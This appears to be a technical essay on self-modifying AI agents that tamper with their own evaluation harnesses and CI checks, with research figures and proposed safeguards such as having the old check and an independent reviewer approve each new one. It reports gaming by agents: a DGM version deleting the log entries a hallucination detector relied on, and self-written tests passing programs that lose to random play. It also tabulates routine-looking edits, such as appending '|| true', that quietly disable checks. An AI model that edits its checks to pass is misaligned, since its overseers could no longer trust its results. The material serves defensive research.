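|---|---|---|
| Execution | Loads and runs a version | Gives the new version extra attempts |
| Evaluation | Turns its output into a score | Counts a crash as a pass |
| Selection | Chooses which versions to keep | Promotes a version that scored worse |
| Recording | Stores scores and versions | Overwrites the score before saving it |
| Propagation | Passes material to later versions | Hands on results from a different run |

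Their auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT 5.6 Luna, read the changes made in each iteration. Four of the five systems revise their own harnesses. The fifth, ScientistOne, is a research system whose agents edit their working files and shared settings.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Average findings inherited by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Not available |
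| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

These shares depend on the auditor's accuracy. To measure it, the researchers inserted matched pairs of tampering and harmless edits into real harness changes. When they pointed out an edit and asked whether it was tampering, Luna was right 89.6% of the time, close to the best model's 90.4%. When Luna had to find the tampering itself, as in the real audit, it found 74.9% of the planted cases and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

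That 6.3% applies to each harmless edit, but an iteration counts as tampered if it contains even one finding. If an iteration has k harmless edits and Luna's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.937ᵏ

An iteration with three harmless edits has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, which would account for AFlow's entire share. With ten edits, the chance is about 48%. False alarms alone could explain ADAS's share only if each iteration had about 29 harmless edits. The planted harmless edits were designed to resemble tampering, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering. The true shares could therefore be higher or lower. The definition of tampering is broad and ignores intent, so an honest bookkeeping mistake can count.

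In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), researchers asked the DGM system to reduce hallucinated tool use, in which an agent claims to have run a tool that it did not run. One version got a perfect score after two modifications by removing the log entries that the detector relied on, despite instructions not to change them.

In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent, 80 to 100 iterations later. This resembles Thompson's compiler, which passed its hidden change on to every compiler it built. Someone who reads only the latest change will miss a fault introduced much earlier. A harness edit is easier to find than Thompson's change because it stays in the source code. It also doesn't need to copy itself, since later versions start from the code of earlier ones. If the edit inflates a version's score, the system is more likely to keep that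 version. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) warns that outsiders could also influence a self-modifying agent through the benchmark it uses to evaluate its revisions.

### Letting the old check judge the new one

An agent can safely write the next version of a check (Vₙ₊₁) if that version must pass the current one (Vₙ) and be approved by someone independent of the agent.

1. The team keeps Vₙ, including its settings and stored examples, outside the agent's reach.
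2. The agent submits Vₙ₊₁ as a proposal, which has no effect on real verdicts yet.
3. Vₙ runs the proposal in a sandbox on past submissions whose correct verdicts the team already knows, and lists every verdict that is wrong.
4. A person or team that the agent cannot act for reads the change and the list, then approves or rejects the proposal.
5. A separate account installs Vₙ₊₁ and archives Vₙ.

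*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests a similar comparison, in which the old evaluator, the new one and a protected reference assess the same fixed set of candidates. This shows which decisions the revision would change and whether those changes are correct. *RegenHarness* (2026) describes a robot control system that also requires each revision to improve on a measure chosen in advance, and returns to the last accepted version if a release fails.

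Suppose the team has stored 40 past submissions, ten of them faulty. An agent proposes a faster Makefile that replaces the test commands with `true`. The new check passes all 40, so Vₙ lists ten wrong verdicts and the team rejects the proposal. The agent must not see the stored submissions; otherwise it could write a check that recognises and rejects the ten faulty ones but passes everything else.

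*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows why an agent should not judge its own proposals. In the experiment, seven models wrote programs to play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model could revise both its program and the program's tests. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, yet 15 of the programs did worse than random play.

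The researchers then added a hidden audit, which compared each new program with the current one and rejected it if it did clearly worse. The audit raised the average final score in the game Breakout for all six models they tested. In a smaller comparison that gave each method the same number of proposals, the average was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided and the system kept the old version after a rejection, and 15.4 with the audit. Much of the benefit in that comparison therefore came from being able to keep the old version.

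### What the rule preserves

Let P be a property that every version of the check should have, such as "the payment tests run on every proposal and the agent cannot change their result". The argument is a proof by induction:

- **Start:** people examine V₀ completely and confirm that it has P.
- **Step:** if Vₙ has P, the procedure installs Vₙ₊₁ only if Vₙ₊₁ also has P.
- **Result:** every later version has P.

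The step is hard to make true because Vₙ and the approver must, between them, catch every proposal that lacks P. The argument also preserves only what P includes. If P does not include security tests, later versions can drop them, and if V₀ has weak tests, the rule does not make them stronger.

No automatic gate can judge every pipeline change correctly. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, without limits on the programs involved, a procedure that always finishes cannot both accept every update that improves the system and reject every one that doesn't. With a bounded test and a known, finite list of proposals, a procedure can try them all, but its guarantee then covers only what the test measures. The original design for a self-rewriting program in *Goedel Machines* requires a proof that each rewrite is beneficial. Few pipeline changes come with such a proof, so teams have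 to rely on stored examples and a reviewer, and reject proposals when in doubt.

After one wrong acceptance, the induction guarantees nothing about the accepted version or any later one, however carefully people apply the rule from then on. Suppose V₅ stops running the tests in the `payments` folder, and none of the stored submissions contains a payment fault. V₄ finds no wrong verdicts, and the approver overlooks the omission, so V₅ is accepted. The agent then proposes V₆, which deletes the payment tests. V₅ doesn't run those tests, so it finds nothing wrong, and to the approver, the change looks like the removal of unused files.

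Small risks add up over many changes. If each change independently has a 1% chance of removing P unnoticed, the chance that 100 successive changes all preserve it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

### Re-checking from an old trusted version

To limit the damage, the team can keep a read-only copy of V₀ and periodically compare the current version directly with it. For example, the team could run both versions on the submissions accepted since the last comparison after every 20 changes. V₀ still runs the payment tests, so it fails any submission that broke payments, even though the current version passed it.

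The team can then search the archive for the version that introduced the fault. It tests the middle version, discards the half that cannot contain the change, and repeats. If every later version also has the fault, seven tests are enough for 100 versions. Everything accepted since the fault appeared, including later changes to the check itself, needs checking again with a version of the check that doesn't have the fault.

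Comparing each version directly with V₀ also catches gradual decline. Guo and colleagues' audit accepts a program that scores slightly below the current one, because scores vary by chance. If a team allows a 5% drop each time, ten successive versions could each score 5% below the last and all pass, leaving the final one at about 60% of the original score. If the team compared each of the ten with V₀ under the same limit, it would reject all but the first.

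*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed standard of this kind for AI evaluators that improve alongside the agents they grade. The system freezes the evaluator for a period, then replaces it only with one that scores higher on a fixed set of examples with known answers. If each estimated score is within η of the true one, the new evaluator's true score can be at most 2η lower than the old one's, because each of the two estimates can be off by up to η. These losses could still add up if the system estimated the scores afresh at every replacement.

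Old versions become less useful with time. V₀ may need a compiler that is no longer available, or reject a legitimate feature introduced after V₀ was written. So now and then, someone has to read the whole current pipeline and approve it as the new starting point.

### The limits of human approval

The rule depends on reviewers who have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that set out to double its merged pull requests with AI. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, but models can make the same mistakes as the agent whose work they review.

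Public projects show similar gaps. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents wrote most of the reviews that did take place. In open-source AI research projects, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, but below 30% of those from developers who ran fleets of agents.

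Even an attentive reviewer may approve a damaging change because it looks routine.

| Edit | Plausible reason | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| `pytest tests` becomes `pytest tests/unit` | Faster runs | Tests of how components work together stop running |
| `\|\| true` after a command | An unreliable tool no longer blocks merges | Real failures count as passes |
| Run the workflow only when `src` changes | Lower costs | Changes to build scripts escape the check |
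| A new version of the test runner | Routine update | New outside code can alter the result |

Tidy code may make such edits harder to notice. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) report approving polished changes faster because they look professional, though the study collected opinions rather than measuring behaviour. An AI auditor could help reviewers choose which edits to read first. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, an approver who read only the flagged edits would miss about one tampering edit in eight.

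### Emergency overrides

Sometimes a team urgently needs to release a fix while the pipeline is broken. The safest override lets that one fix through without changing the check. Someone merges it while the check is still failing, and the project's history records that the fix did not pass.

Disabling a test to get a green mark is riskier, because it installs a new version of the check that nobody has tested or approved. If a team has to do this, the edit should expire automatically and restore Vₙ. The team can then run the restored check on everything merged in the meantime and, if it still wants the edit, submit it as an ordinary proposal. The override should also require a credential that the agent does not have. Otherwise the agent could avoid the rule by declaring an emergency.

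### Agents that administer the CI service

The rule also fails if the agent administers the service that hosts Vₙ, because an administrator can typically replace the software on the build machines, read the keys that sign results, or change who must approve a proposal.

One solution is to have the agent write its changes to the service as text files, which a separate program applies after approval. Zuul, a CI system that keeps its configuration in repositories, suits this approach fairly well. Zuul's *Project Configuration* distinguishes "config-projects", whose jobs run with elevated privileges, from untrusted projects, and says that people are expected to examine changes to config-projects carefully before merging them. A team could let an agent propose changes to a config-project but not merge them.

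Some administrative tasks, such as diagnosing a stuck machine, need live access. A team could give an agent that access and use a second, smaller service that the agent does not administer to run the checks that code must pass before merging.

Some projects also use agents as steps in the pipeline, for example to review each change. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) distinguishes edits to such an agent's run settings from edits to its instructions. If the agent's output affects the verdict, both kinds of edit change the check and need approval.

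### Strict separation and speed

Human review can take much longer than the work it covers. In Soualhi and Suleiman's two datasets, agents' changes to both program and infrastructure took a median of 49.8 hours to merge in one and 15.6 hours in the other when people other than the author reviewed or commented on them, and about half an hour when nobody did. Reviewers probably choose the harder changes, so review itself may not cause the whole difference.

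At He and colleagues' company, reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of pull requests as human review declined. This offers some support for reviewing less, but reverts are a poor guide to the safety of pipeline changes. Failed tests or user complaints often expose a broken program, whereas a pipeline that has stopped running a test simply passes changes that the test would have failed.

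Practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* report that requiring approval for every change causes delays, and that requiring it only for important changes causes fewer. A new test could merge automatically if every existing test still runs and gives the same result. Changes to the commands, dependencies, permissions or existing tests would need a person's approval. Only about one in 14 agent pull requests in Ghaleb's data changed CI configuration, but a team would also have to require approval for changes to Makefiles, scripts and other files the pipeline uses.

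Keeping a fixed standard outside the agent's reach does not have to slow progress. Iacob and colleagues' system could replace its AI code reviewer only under the rule described above, and it produced a coding agent that solved 82.1% of held-out tasks. A similar search without an evolving reviewer produced an agent that solved 75.0%. Both searches also used the benchmark's own tests, so the result does not show that an AI reviewer can replace such tests.

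Most of the delay comes from waiting for people to review changes. Installing each new version from a separate account and archiving the old one can be automated and takes little time. A team under pressure should therefore review fewer low-risk changes rather than let the agent install its own. A later check can find a change that a reviewer missed, but only if the agent could not alter the archived version used for comparison.
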